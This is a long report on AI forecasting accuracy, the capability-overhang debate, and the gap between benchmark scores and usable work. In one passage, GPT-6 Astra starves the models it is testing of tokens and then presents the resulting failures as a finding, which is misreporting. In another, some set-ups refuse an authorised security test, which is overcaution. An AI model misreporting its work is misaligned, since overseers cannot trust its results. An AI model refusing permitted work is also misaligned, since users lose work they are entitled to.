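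Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Their modest disagreement about whether AI research can speed itself up leads to a gap of more than a decade because, without an explosion, the remaining obstacles take ordinary time to overcome. Erdil still expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

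Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, falls between the two. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people overreacted to METR's assessment after ignoring months of similar reports from Anthropic and OpenAI. He warns that when growth is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can move the date a lot.

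*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the AI Futures Project's update. One objection is that METR probably credited AI with gains that came from more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. By Redwood Research's formula, twice the usual amount of experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks a sensible company would have given its researchers more chips as AI made them more productive.

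He also doubts that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers nearly as much as they report. He calculates that if AI made each of them seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. OpenAI's question was more careful than an emoji poll, but GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the estimate excludes whatever AI was already contributing by then.

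His other objection would hold even if METR were exactly right. METR's evidence is about AI research, and a system that excels at AI research may still need data from the outside world before it excels at medicine, management or law. So forecasters who already expected this bottleneck in October had no reason to change their forecasts on this point in November.

Wiblin considers fully automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, about a year earlier than he thought in January. He still sees a real chance that it will take until the mid-2030s. Nobody knows how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people, and current models may lack some crucial ability, such as learning from few examples, that present training methods can't easily supply. Automating AI research might also make little difference at first, most likely because experiments would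 have to wait for chips. Past productivity gains give some reason for caution. One AI researcher told Wiblin that work that took a doctoral student a year a decade ago now takes an afternoon, thanks to shared code and better tools, yet the field advanced at a roughly constant pace. Wiblin also expects compute growth to slow after about 2030.

He is also unsure how much training on coding and mathematics improves other abilities. If it improves them a lot, more of the same training might be enough, but otherwise AI could become a superhuman programmer and still be a mediocre manager. He thinks AI companies may know the answer from their own experiments, but he has seen nothing published that settles it.

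### Scoring past forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders usually expected slightly too much progress, and what they predicted would take six months tended to take six to 18.

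Other forecasters have published their own reckonings, and the main results are these:

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
| AI 2027, April 2025: best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| AI 2027, April 2025: largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too slow |
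| Todd, August 2025: FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| Cotra, January 2026: best 50% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by September | Too slow |

Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a prize of $1 million each. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences answered the December 2024 survey, and their median forecast for this was 28 years too late. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had assumed that AI would answer hard questions with known solutions well before it found new ideas. As late as July 2026, Wiblin remarked that the surge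 in AI mathematics he had once expected soon had not yet arrived.

In January, Cotra forecast a year-end time horizon of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She had allowed for a recent speed-up but stayed fairly close to the long-run trend. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In March, less than two months after her forecast, Cotra concluded that it was too low and raised it to more than 100 hours. The new forecast may turn out slightly too high. If a 40-hour horizon in September doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach only about 80 hours by the end of December, although the new test suite makes the comparison rough.

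Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research forecast too much progress and then too little, within about a year. Early in 2025 he considered it quite plausible that the best models would have an eight-hour horizon by late summer, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. In August he cut the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15% and saw no particular reason to expect faster progress over the next two years. He predicted that the horizon would double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. METR has since found a doubling time of about 110 days. At that rate, the horizon would reach two weeks a year earlier than he predicted.

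### The case of *AI 2027*

The best-known forecast of the period is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The forecasters considered that year the most likely, but their median estimates were later because they allowed for many ways progress could take longer. Readers often treated 2027 as the central estimate.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found in September 2025 that reality was only about a month behind the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, were harsher in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared the actual growth of each measurable quantity with its predicted growth and found that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, their preliminary figure had risen to 75% by July.

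Individual predictions varied widely around this average. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they rose only 2.5 percentage points. Participants in a separate forecasting survey also overestimated scores on this test, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June, as the scenario had predicted, but its annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

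The scenario also overestimated how much AI would speed up the companies' own engineers. At the end of 2025, its authors thought the speed-up was only about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Part of the error was that the scenario overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

The group now thinks AI's contribution to research has overtaken what the *AI 2027* scenario projected. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Much of that lead disappears if METR's estimate is too high or describes only Anthropic. Actual revenue, for which the data are firmer, was roughly in line with the scenario's figures but is now well above them.

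Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have often changed their forecast dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the previous estimate, and Lifland's by a similar amount. According to the AI Futures Project, one of their main differences was whether the time horizon was doubling every 4 months or every 4.5. They revise openly as evidence arrives, but a median that moves by more than a year within a few months is a poor basis for planning around a particular date.

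### Which way forecasts tend to miss

Todd traces most of the low benchmark forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began with reasoning models would last, so many forecasters, including him, chose a pace between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how scores move on a hard test. A rise from 2% to 4% can reflect as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so slow gains at low scores often come just before very fast ones. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% nine months later.

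Scores near the top of the scale have less room to rise. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was already 72% when *AI 2027* appeared, and the forecasts for it were too high. Forecasters should therefore expect surprises mainly on tests where the best models still score poorly, and much smaller gains on tests those models have nearly solved.

Real-world forecasts have been too high for some measures and too low for others. Revenue grew faster than almost everyone expected, though Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. AI helped engineers less in 2025 than *AI 2027* predicted, but in 2026, if METR is right, it helped them far more than the same authors expected. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or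 employment by now, and Todd finds none.

This record is too short and too uniform to justify moving every predicted date earlier. Nearly all the scored forecasts cover a single period in which progress sped up, so their errors have a common cause. If progress had slowed to its 2023 pace, the same cautious forecasts would have predicted too much progress. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. This lack is worst for the predictions that matter most. Forecasters can check a predicted benchmark score within a year, but no forecast of fully automated AI research has come due yet.

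## Can models already do more than developers and users ask of them?

Most people use AI models for less than the models can do, but nobody has measured how much less. OpenAI's best-known figure, that heavy users get seven times as much "thinking" from ChatGPT as typical ones, compares users with each other, not with what the models can do. Programmers have not run out of uses for the models. Once models became reliable enough in late 2025, many developers handed over most of their coding and were then limited by the time they had to choose tasks and check results. Even so, many customers pick cheaper models over the strongest one.

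The argument that models can already do more than people ask of them is that AI companies release better models every few months, while their customers take years to change software, procedures and habits. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview from May 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, compares AI to the tractor. The first tractor appeared in the 1890s, but tractors did not outnumber horses on American farms until the 1960s. Cherny also recalls a 1990 magazine article about companies that had bought computers. The ones that became more productive had thrown out their filing cabinets and reorganised around the computer, rather than putting one in a corner for a single job.

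Farmers adopted tractors slowly for two reasons. They needed money and training before they could use a machine that would have helped them. Early tractors that could handle wheat also could not handle corn, so they were not yet useful on many farms. In the case of AI, people who believe in a large overhang stress users' lack of training, while sceptics stress the tasks that models still cannot do.

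### What "overhang" means

The phrase "capability overhang" originally referred to abilities that nobody had discovered. In his newsletter *Import AI 310*, Anthropic's Jack Clark (2022) discussed a list of 137 abilities that had appeared in language models as they grew, from arithmetic to Swahili proverbs. Researchers knew of these only because somebody had built a test for each. Clark concluded that models were far more capable than people thought, since they probably had other abilities that nobody had tested for. In March 2023 he applied the term to GPT-4, writing that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what the model could do (quoted in Willison, 2023).

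By late 2025, AI companies were using the phrase "capability overhang" for abilities that they knew about but customers did not use. In November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can already do "immense", without giving a figure. On 23 December, OpenAI predicted on X that progress towards human-level AI in 2026 would depend on closing this gap as well as on research, according to Blockchain.News' *Closing the AI Capability Overhang* (2025). Around the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote of a "model overhang" in a blog post that The Decoder covered.

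Cherny prefers "product overhang", which puts the responsibility on developers. He means that a model can do something but nobody has built the product that lets it. Orange Pill Wiki's *Deployment Overhang* uses its title for what users and organisations have not yet learned to do, and distinguishes this from two older terms about hardware:

| Term | What exists | What lags behind |
|---|---|---|
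| Compute overhang | Computing power | The amount developers use to train frontier models |
| Hardware overhang | Capable hardware | Algorithms that make full use of it |
| Capability overhang, as Clark used it in 2022 | Abilities of a trained model | Testers' knowledge of them |
| Capability, model or deployment overhang, since 2025 | Known abilities | What people and organisations do with them |
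| Product overhang | Known abilities | Products that give access to them |

A compute overhang has different consequences from unused ability, or a capability overhang. Suppose all developers stopped training larger models for three years while the available computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year. When they resumed, they could immediately train with about 16 times as much computing power, and capabilities might jump. Some people therefore argue for steady progress, because society would find sudden jumps harder to handle. In *mesaoptimizer's shortform*, the forum user mesaoptimizer attributes a version of this argument to Paul Christiano and is not persuaded by it. After a compute overhang, somebody still has to train the more capable model, whereas with a capability overhang the model already exists and its effects could spread as soon as people learned to use it.

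### How OpenAI measured the gap

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) defines the overhang as the difference between what AI tools can do and how typical users are using them. To estimate how deeply people use ChatGPT, the company counted reasoning tokens, which a model writes while it works out an answer. It included only subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, who all have the same access to reasoning models. It then compared the median subscriber with one at the 95th percentile, who uses more reasoning tokens than 95% of subscribers.

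| Compared with the median Plus subscriber | Reasoning tokens in total | Reasoning tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile | 7 times | Almost 3 times |
| Average OpenAI employee | 15 times | More than 5 times |

Dividing the totals by the per-message figures suggests that heavy subscribers send about two and a half times as many messages as typical subscribers, and OpenAI's staff up to three times as many. The rest of the difference comes from requests that make the model reason for longer. The employee figure is an average, though, which a few extremely heavy users can raise far above the median. It also leaves out Codex, the programming tool that many of OpenAI's engineers use most.

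OpenAI also found that, among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. OpenAI warns that the $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who subscribe there may be unusually keen users. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well a whole country uses AI.

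The figures for companies are more direct evidence that features go unused. Among active ChatGPT Enterprise users, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Search and reasoning would probably help at least occasionally in almost any office job, though some users may have had no data to analyse.

Reasoning tokens measure how much work the model does, which can be a poor guide to the value of the result. An impossible question may use more tokens than one the model answers correctly at once. More efficient models also need fewer tokens for the same problem, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath. A user who switches to a better model could therefore get more done but appear to use AI less deeply.

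The ratio also doesn't measure how much of the models' ability goes unused. If every subscriber doubled their use, everyone would get more out of the model, but heavy users would still use seven times as much as typical ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its measure doesn't capture the most the models can do, and argues that the figures understate the overhang because they exclude the most advanced users. That would be right if most people had work that called for such heavy use, but the data don't show whether they do.

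OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. People whose work suits AI would be likely to use those features and to save time, so the survey can't show that other workers would save as much time by using the same features.

OpenAI's executives made broader claims about the sevenfold figure as they repeated it. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) described the count of tokens as "thinking power". The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, then wrote that frontier users use "seven times the amount of intelligence" of the average user, as Fortune (2026) reported. Nagasaki's "100 times" changed similarly. It was probably an amount of computing at first, and it became a claim about ability. *AI for self empowerment* also defines the overhang differently, as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it,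 and says that its size is hard to understand.

### Slow customers or weak products?

A company that sells AI gains from blaming disappointing results on slow adoption, because this avoids faulting the product and gives customers a reason to buy more. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George Osborne (2026) warned that countries could fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, which forms partnerships with governments. The report he was launching offers governments OpenAI programmes in education, health and other fields.

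Other OpenAI executives made the same case. Fidji Simo, then in charge of the company's products, proposed closing the gap with a "super-assistant", a platform for automating businesses and a more independent Codex in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, said workers gave AI tasks that were too small, such as simple searches, or far too big, according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* noted that OpenAI was reportedly considering plans costing up to $20,000 a month, which only much better agents could justify.

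In February 2026, the technology analyst Benedict Evans suggested that talk of a "capability gap" was a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacked clear product-market fit, meaning a product that many people want enough to pay for (quoted in Willison, 2026). He pointed out that 90% or more of ChatGPT's users paid nothing.

OpenAI's staff provide some evidence that habits limit how people use models, since they have both the models and the skills. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked how close OpenAI was to having AI agents that would settle most matters between colleagues and pass only the rest on to them. Altman said it was very far from that. He suspected the company hadn't tried, because people get stuck in their ways and much else was going well. But he was guessing about what the models could do,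 and a serious attempt might have shown that they weren't ready.

Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that slow adoption can't explain why AI companies earn so little compared with human workers. Employers hire people all the time, although they can't be sure whom they are getting and a bad choice is expensive. Copying an AI model already known to do the job well would be much less risky. He reasoned that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on models if they were as capable as office workers, who together earn tens of trillions. He put AI companies' revenue at four orders of magnitude below those wages, but the gap was nearer three, as OpenAI and Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $30 billion at the time.

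His argument is strong against the idea that models could already replace most office workers and employers haven't noticed, but weaker against the more modest claim that models could do many more individual tasks than people give them. A company can hire a person without redesigning its work, but an AI that can do only a third of a job has to fit into the work of someone who does the rest. Kevin Scott of Microsoft believes models can do more than they are now used for, but he warns against expecting very fast deployment everywhere, because the surrounding systems, costs and rules may not be ready.

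Users also need time to find out what a model can do. In *Import AI 438*, Clark says he asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a simulation of predators and prey, and in about five minutes it wrote a program that had once taken him several weeks. He argues that people without spare time and curiosity never see such results, because they ask only everyday questions, such as how to roast a turkey. Better products could help users discover what models can do, but users would still need a reason to want something like a simulation.

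### Has hidden ability grown or shrunk?

The undiscovered abilities that Clark first wrote about matter most for safety. A company that tests a model for a dangerous ability with poor prompts and tools may wrongly conclude that the model is safe to release. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this elicitation overhang has grown or shrunk since GPT-4.

Those who think the gap between what models can do and what people ask of them has grown point out that developers are racing to train new models and do little research on getting more out of old ones. When OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew about most of the abilities that people later found in it. Better prompts, further training and better scaffolds revealed them over several years, and the same should happen with today's models. Some progress would then continue during a pause in training, because people would keep discovering what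 existing models could do.

Those who think the gap has shrunk reply that reinforcement learning now draws out much of a model's ability before release. They also challenge the other side to name a useful task that a current model fails at but could manage with a better set-up. They note that METR worked hard on scaffolds for its tests and gained less than it would have by waiting six months for a better model. Using far more computing power on each answer might bring abilities forward by six to 12 months, but at an impractical cost. Their opponents answer that the lack of an example proves little, since few people three years earlier could have named the techniques in use today.

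A direct test would be to apply today's methods to the best model from a year ago and see how close it comes to today's best. DeepSeek-R1's gain over DeepSeek-V3 is a partial example, but whether reinforcement learning uncovered hidden ability or added new ability is partly a matter of definition. *AI in 2025* mentions a "deflationary theory" in which reinforcement learning only makes a model succeed more often on the first try at things it could already do sometimes, and remarks that this isn't saying much even if it is right. A programmer has little use for a model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts unless something can pick out the right attempt. Training that raises the rate to nine in ten makes the model useful, whether or not the ability was already there.

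Hidden ability has therefore probably shrunk in programming and mathematics, where developers have trained models the most. It seems more likely to remain in messy work whose results are hard to check. Agents that run a small shop or operate a web browser have made mistakes that the same models seldom make when they write code. This may be partly because companies have put much more training and engineering into coding, but using a browser may also be harder for a language model.

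Specialised tools can still make a large difference. Clark reports a security test on a university's computer network in which purpose-built software raised existing models to the level of human professionals. Several other set-ups found nothing, but some of these refused the task, so the comparison exaggerates how much ability the new software uncovered.

### Uses appear when models become reliable

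People doubted early on that anyone would find much use for language models. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out, the blogger nostalgebraist forecast in *gpt-4 prediction* (2022) that GPT-4 would not be very useful. The post predicted that for at least a year, businesses would use GPT-4 about as much as GPT-3 and for the same kinds of work, such as marketing copy. nostalgebraist assumed there was an enormous overhang because nobody knew how to use these models. In this view, GPT-3 would have been more useful than GPT-4 was going to be if people had understood it perfectly.

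The blogger added that either this forecast or OpenAI's prediction of dramatic revenue growth would come true, but not both. OpenAI's revenue did grow dramatically, but the forecast was more accurate about the kinds of work GPT-4 could do. One of its examples of a fundamentally new use was an AI that could do everything expected of a junior software developer, and GPT-4 fell far short of that in its first year.

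Coding agents became useful to many programmers quite suddenly. Willison (2026) dates the change to November 2025 in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and its Codex versions. Claude Code was already nine months old, but he had not used it daily because he had to correct it too often. With Opus 4.5, its results were usually right. He and many others experimented with the agents over the December holidays and were using them for real work by January.

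A modest gain in reliability can greatly increase how much people use an agent. Suppose a job takes a programmer 60 minutes, and telling an agent what to do and checking the result takes 30. If the agent fails, she does the job herself. With a 40% success rate, using the agent takes 66 minutes on average (30 + 0.6 × 60), which is longer than doing the job without it. At 60% it takes 54 minutes, and at 90% it takes 36. An improvement from 40% to 60% therefore makes the agent worth using for every job of this kind, and use can jump within weeks.

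Willison describes similar changes later in 2026. In August, Claude Fable 5 built him a game about a raccoon heist that played poorly, and a version by GPT-5.6 Sol was dull after 90 seconds. In the autumn, he told Claude Opus 5.5 that a strategy game needed to be a lot more fun. The model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining. With Claude Fable 5.2, he published eight releases of his two main software projects in three weeks and solved problems he had been putting off for years. He is an unusually skilled and enthusiastic user, so his experience can't be taken as typical, but it shows that one person can have a long list of uses that only a better model can handle.

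The history of Claude Code supports both explanations of slow use: missing products and models that are not yet good enough. Cherny says he built it because he sensed a product overhang. In late 2024, programming tools mostly completed lines of code, and he believed that the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could do more. A fifth of Anthropic's engineers used his prototype on the first day. Yet *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a summary of one of his talks, reports that the product fit the market poorly in its first months because the model was not good enough. He had designed it for the model he expected six months later, and it succeeded once Claude Opus 4 arrived.

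New companies, which have few old habits to change, have moved fastest. In spring 2026 Cherny asked about 200 founders at the start-up programme Y Combinator how much of their code Claude wrote. About half raised their hands for all of it, and one person for none. These were software companies with small, new codebases, and Cherny acknowledges that models still make mistakes in large, complicated codebases such as NASA's. When he had an AI agent book eight flights and five hotels, it got everything right except one hotel, which cost about $5,000 a night. The agent saved him hours, but he still had to check the bookings.

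### Two simulated days with a stronger model

METR has explored what would limit its own staff if models became much more capable. In March 2026, Thomas Kwa (2026) described a two-hour game in which a manager and two researchers pretended to have AI with a 200-hour time horizon. That was about 17 times the horizon of the best model at the time, and models would reach it around May 2027 if horizons keep doubling at the present rate. The imagined AI had an 80% horizon of 40 hours and wrote as well as a new METR employee when given the right background information. In the game, everyone outside METR still had the technology of February 2026.

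The players kept their real priorities and entered their own actions and their agents' instructions in a shared spreadsheet, hour by hour. Kwa acted as referee and decided how well the AI did on tasks that are hard to check. Each half-day took 15 minutes to play, and the group played two working days. Most players guessed that they had done one to two weeks of work, or three to five times as much as they would have with the AI of February 2026.

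Agents carried out ideas almost as quickly as the players could describe them, so the players spent their time deciding what to ask for and understanding the results. One researcher spent the first day giving instructions for better systems to collect data from people, and the second day trying to understand what his colleagues' agents had built. The agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work overnight, but only on suitable jobs, such as improving a well-defined score, so the players had to plan their projects to have such a job ready each evening.

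Other people and slow experiments would limit a real project even more. Kwa sketched a future METR study that would take about 42 days from idea to publication. Agents would work for only about eight hours of that, not counting the time spent running experiments. In three hours they would write code that would have taken more than two weeks in 2024. But METR would wait ten days for access to an unreleased model and 14 days for its developer to review the findings, and would need more than a week for internal reviews. If the agents did their eight hours of work instantly, the study would finish less than 1% sooner.

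Staff would adapt by running several projects at once. Tom Cunningham, who took part, suggested agents could also predict what reviewers would say or what a survey would find, so researchers could improve a draft before sending it out. He compared his role to a senior scientist's, reviewing other people's work all day, and worried that junior staff would struggle to contribute.

From the lower guess of a threefold gain, Kwa derived a rough formula:

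speed-up = (increase in time horizon)^0.39

If this relationship held over a wider range, a horizon 100 times longer would make METR's staff about six times as fast. The upper guess of fivefold would give an exponent of 0.57 and make them about 14 times as fast. Nobody did the simulated work, and Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated the guesses. Still, METR (2026) gives an independent reason to expect diminishing returns. A model with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

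The players never ran out of things to ask for. In this small test, a much more capable model remained useful, but each further gain in ability helped less because people could not judge the results any faster.

### Do customers want the strongest model?

Spending data from the summer of 2026 suggest that many companies don't need the best model for most of their work. *Nobody Wants Anthropic’s Best AI Model Anymore* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that uses data from 70,000 American businesses, collected by the payments company Ramp. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, had levelled off at 11% of these businesses' spending on Anthropic's tools. They were keeping it for their most complex tasks and using Anthropic's older models or cheap Chinese ones for the rest. Miles Clements, a partner at the investment firm Accel, told the newspaper that most people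 don't need frontier models. His opinion carries some weight because Accel has invested $1 billion in Anthropic and would profit if most people did need them.

The headline's claim that nobody wants Fable 5 is greatly exaggerated. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $65 billion in July. If Ramp's customers were typical, the model would account for 11% of that, or about $7 billion a year. Customers had also had less than eight weeks of uninterrupted access when Landymore wrote, because the American government restricted the model's export three days after its release in June and it did not return until 1 July.

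Developers had already planned for customers who want something cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents Terra and Luna as cheaper alternatives to the flagship, Sol. A cheap model in 2026 can be as good as the flagship from a few months earlier. Willison calls Claude Opus 5.5, released four weeks after Landymore's article, "cheap Fable". A company that doesn't pay for the strongest model may only be waiting for the same ability at a lower price.

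Customers' satisfaction with current models is a poor guide to what they will buy later. A business that wanted marketing copy could have been satisfied with GPT-3, and one that wanted help completing lines of code could have been satisfied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But most of the revenue from later models came from work that those two could not do, such as building whole programs. Emberson and Sevilla also estimate that total demand for tokens is growing faster than supply.

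For any one task, though, a model can become good enough that a better one would add nothing. Once a model sorts a company's invoices without errors, for example, the company will choose by price. A developer that spends billions of dollars on a much stronger model therefore has to earn the money back from tasks that no cheaper model can do, and has only a short time before cheaper models catch up.

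## Why do gains on tests not bring equal gains in work?

Gains on tests bring smaller gains in finished work mainly because tests leave out the vaguer parts of a job and people still have to check and use what AI produces. In November 2026, none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work met the standard it sets for employees. Programmers with AI tools have written up to 180% more code but released only about 30% more software. Slow adoption also contributes, though probably less among programmers, who took up AI early, than in most other jobs.

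### Two explanations and how to tell them apart

Supporters of the overhang argument think models are already very useful but people and companies are slow to adopt them. The rival explanation is that models are less useful than their scores suggest. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) allows for both explanations when users find a model weaker than its test results. They may not know how to prompt it, or the test may represent real tasks poorly.

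The two explanations predict different observations:

| Situation | If adoption is slow | If models are less useful than their scores |
|---|---|---|
| A model gets a real task and the information a new employee would have | The result is good enough to use | The result needs correcting |
| Staff use the same model for a year | Their gains keep growing | Their gains soon level off |
| A much better model comes out | Output changes little at first | Output soon rises among people who already use AI |

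Even if the model's work in a particular job is good and people use it, the finished product may still depend on steps that AI doesn't speed up.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested the first situation by giving six models 11 tasks from the work its own staff do. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new hire. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

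*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded AI models' work against a list of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of this work or sent it back for revision.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and failed more often on tasks that called for judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still drew a chart too crowded to read easily. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into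 experiments someone could run.

In November Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none met the employee standard. Users' lack of skill can't easily explain this, because Epoch AI's staff know the models well and supplied the background information themselves. But the test allowed only one attempt, which is stricter than office work. A new employee whose chart is too crowded is told so and draws another, and a model might also pass on its second try.

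The trial covers one small organisation with high standards, and it leaves out work that AI can already do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. So a score on the remaining tasks understates how much of the organisation's work models can handle.

Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds important gaps in many tasks, but says they are no longer simple errors. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, since a model can do most of a task as well as an expert and still ruin it with one bad decision.

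### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In software, researchers can measure the difference between passing a test and doing acceptable work. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to grade a model's repairs to real open-source projects, but the people who maintain those projects may reject code that passes.

METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automated tests had been passed by 265 of the changes. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, meaning add it to the project's main version, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

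Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes to review that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Based on the adjusted rates, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points lower than the adjusted test score.

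Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or did not solve the reported problem. Newer Anthropic models had fewer style problems, and METR thinks better prompting could also reduce them. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the models had no chance to respond to comments.

METR's evidence that models are less useful than their test scores suggest is much firmer than its evidence that they are improving more slowly in practice than on tests. Approval rates rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. Among only the models that were the best when released, the difference fell to four points, with a standard error of 12, so it may be zero. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the finding that half of the changes would fail may no longer hold.

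Automated tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI points out that developers often write a project's tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject another valid solution. METR checked failed changes for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one. In its sample, the tests passed bad work far more often than they failed good work.

### What tests leave out

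People who build tests usually tidy up the tasks before giving them to a model. For one set of tasks that Epoch AI describes, reviewers made sure the instructions and materials were complete. In most jobs, people have to notice when something is missing and ask the right person for it.

On a benchmark called HiL-Bench, models did much worse when programming and database tasks were altered to remove information or make the request ambiguous or contradictory, even though they could ask a simulated user questions. According to the essay *AI's Reliability Gap*, they solved 75 to 89% of the complete tasks in at least one of three tries, but only 4 to 24% of the altered ones. The best model had since reached about 29% on these.

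Scores also depend heavily on how good the work has to be. Fortune (2026) reports an MIT study that graded AI's work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that someone could use it without edits. Models from late 2025 reached 7 on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of a 9, for superior work, never exceeded 50% at any task length. MIT's 65% is a more favourable result than Epoch AI's 65%, which is the share of requirements met in tasks where the work was not good enough.

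Models do far worse when they must get every part of a large project right. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from fields such as banking and product management, with information spread across many documents. The Decoder reports that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks, although at least one model scored 50% or more on 60 of them. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from reading several documents together, so their mistakes are also harder for a reviewer to spot.

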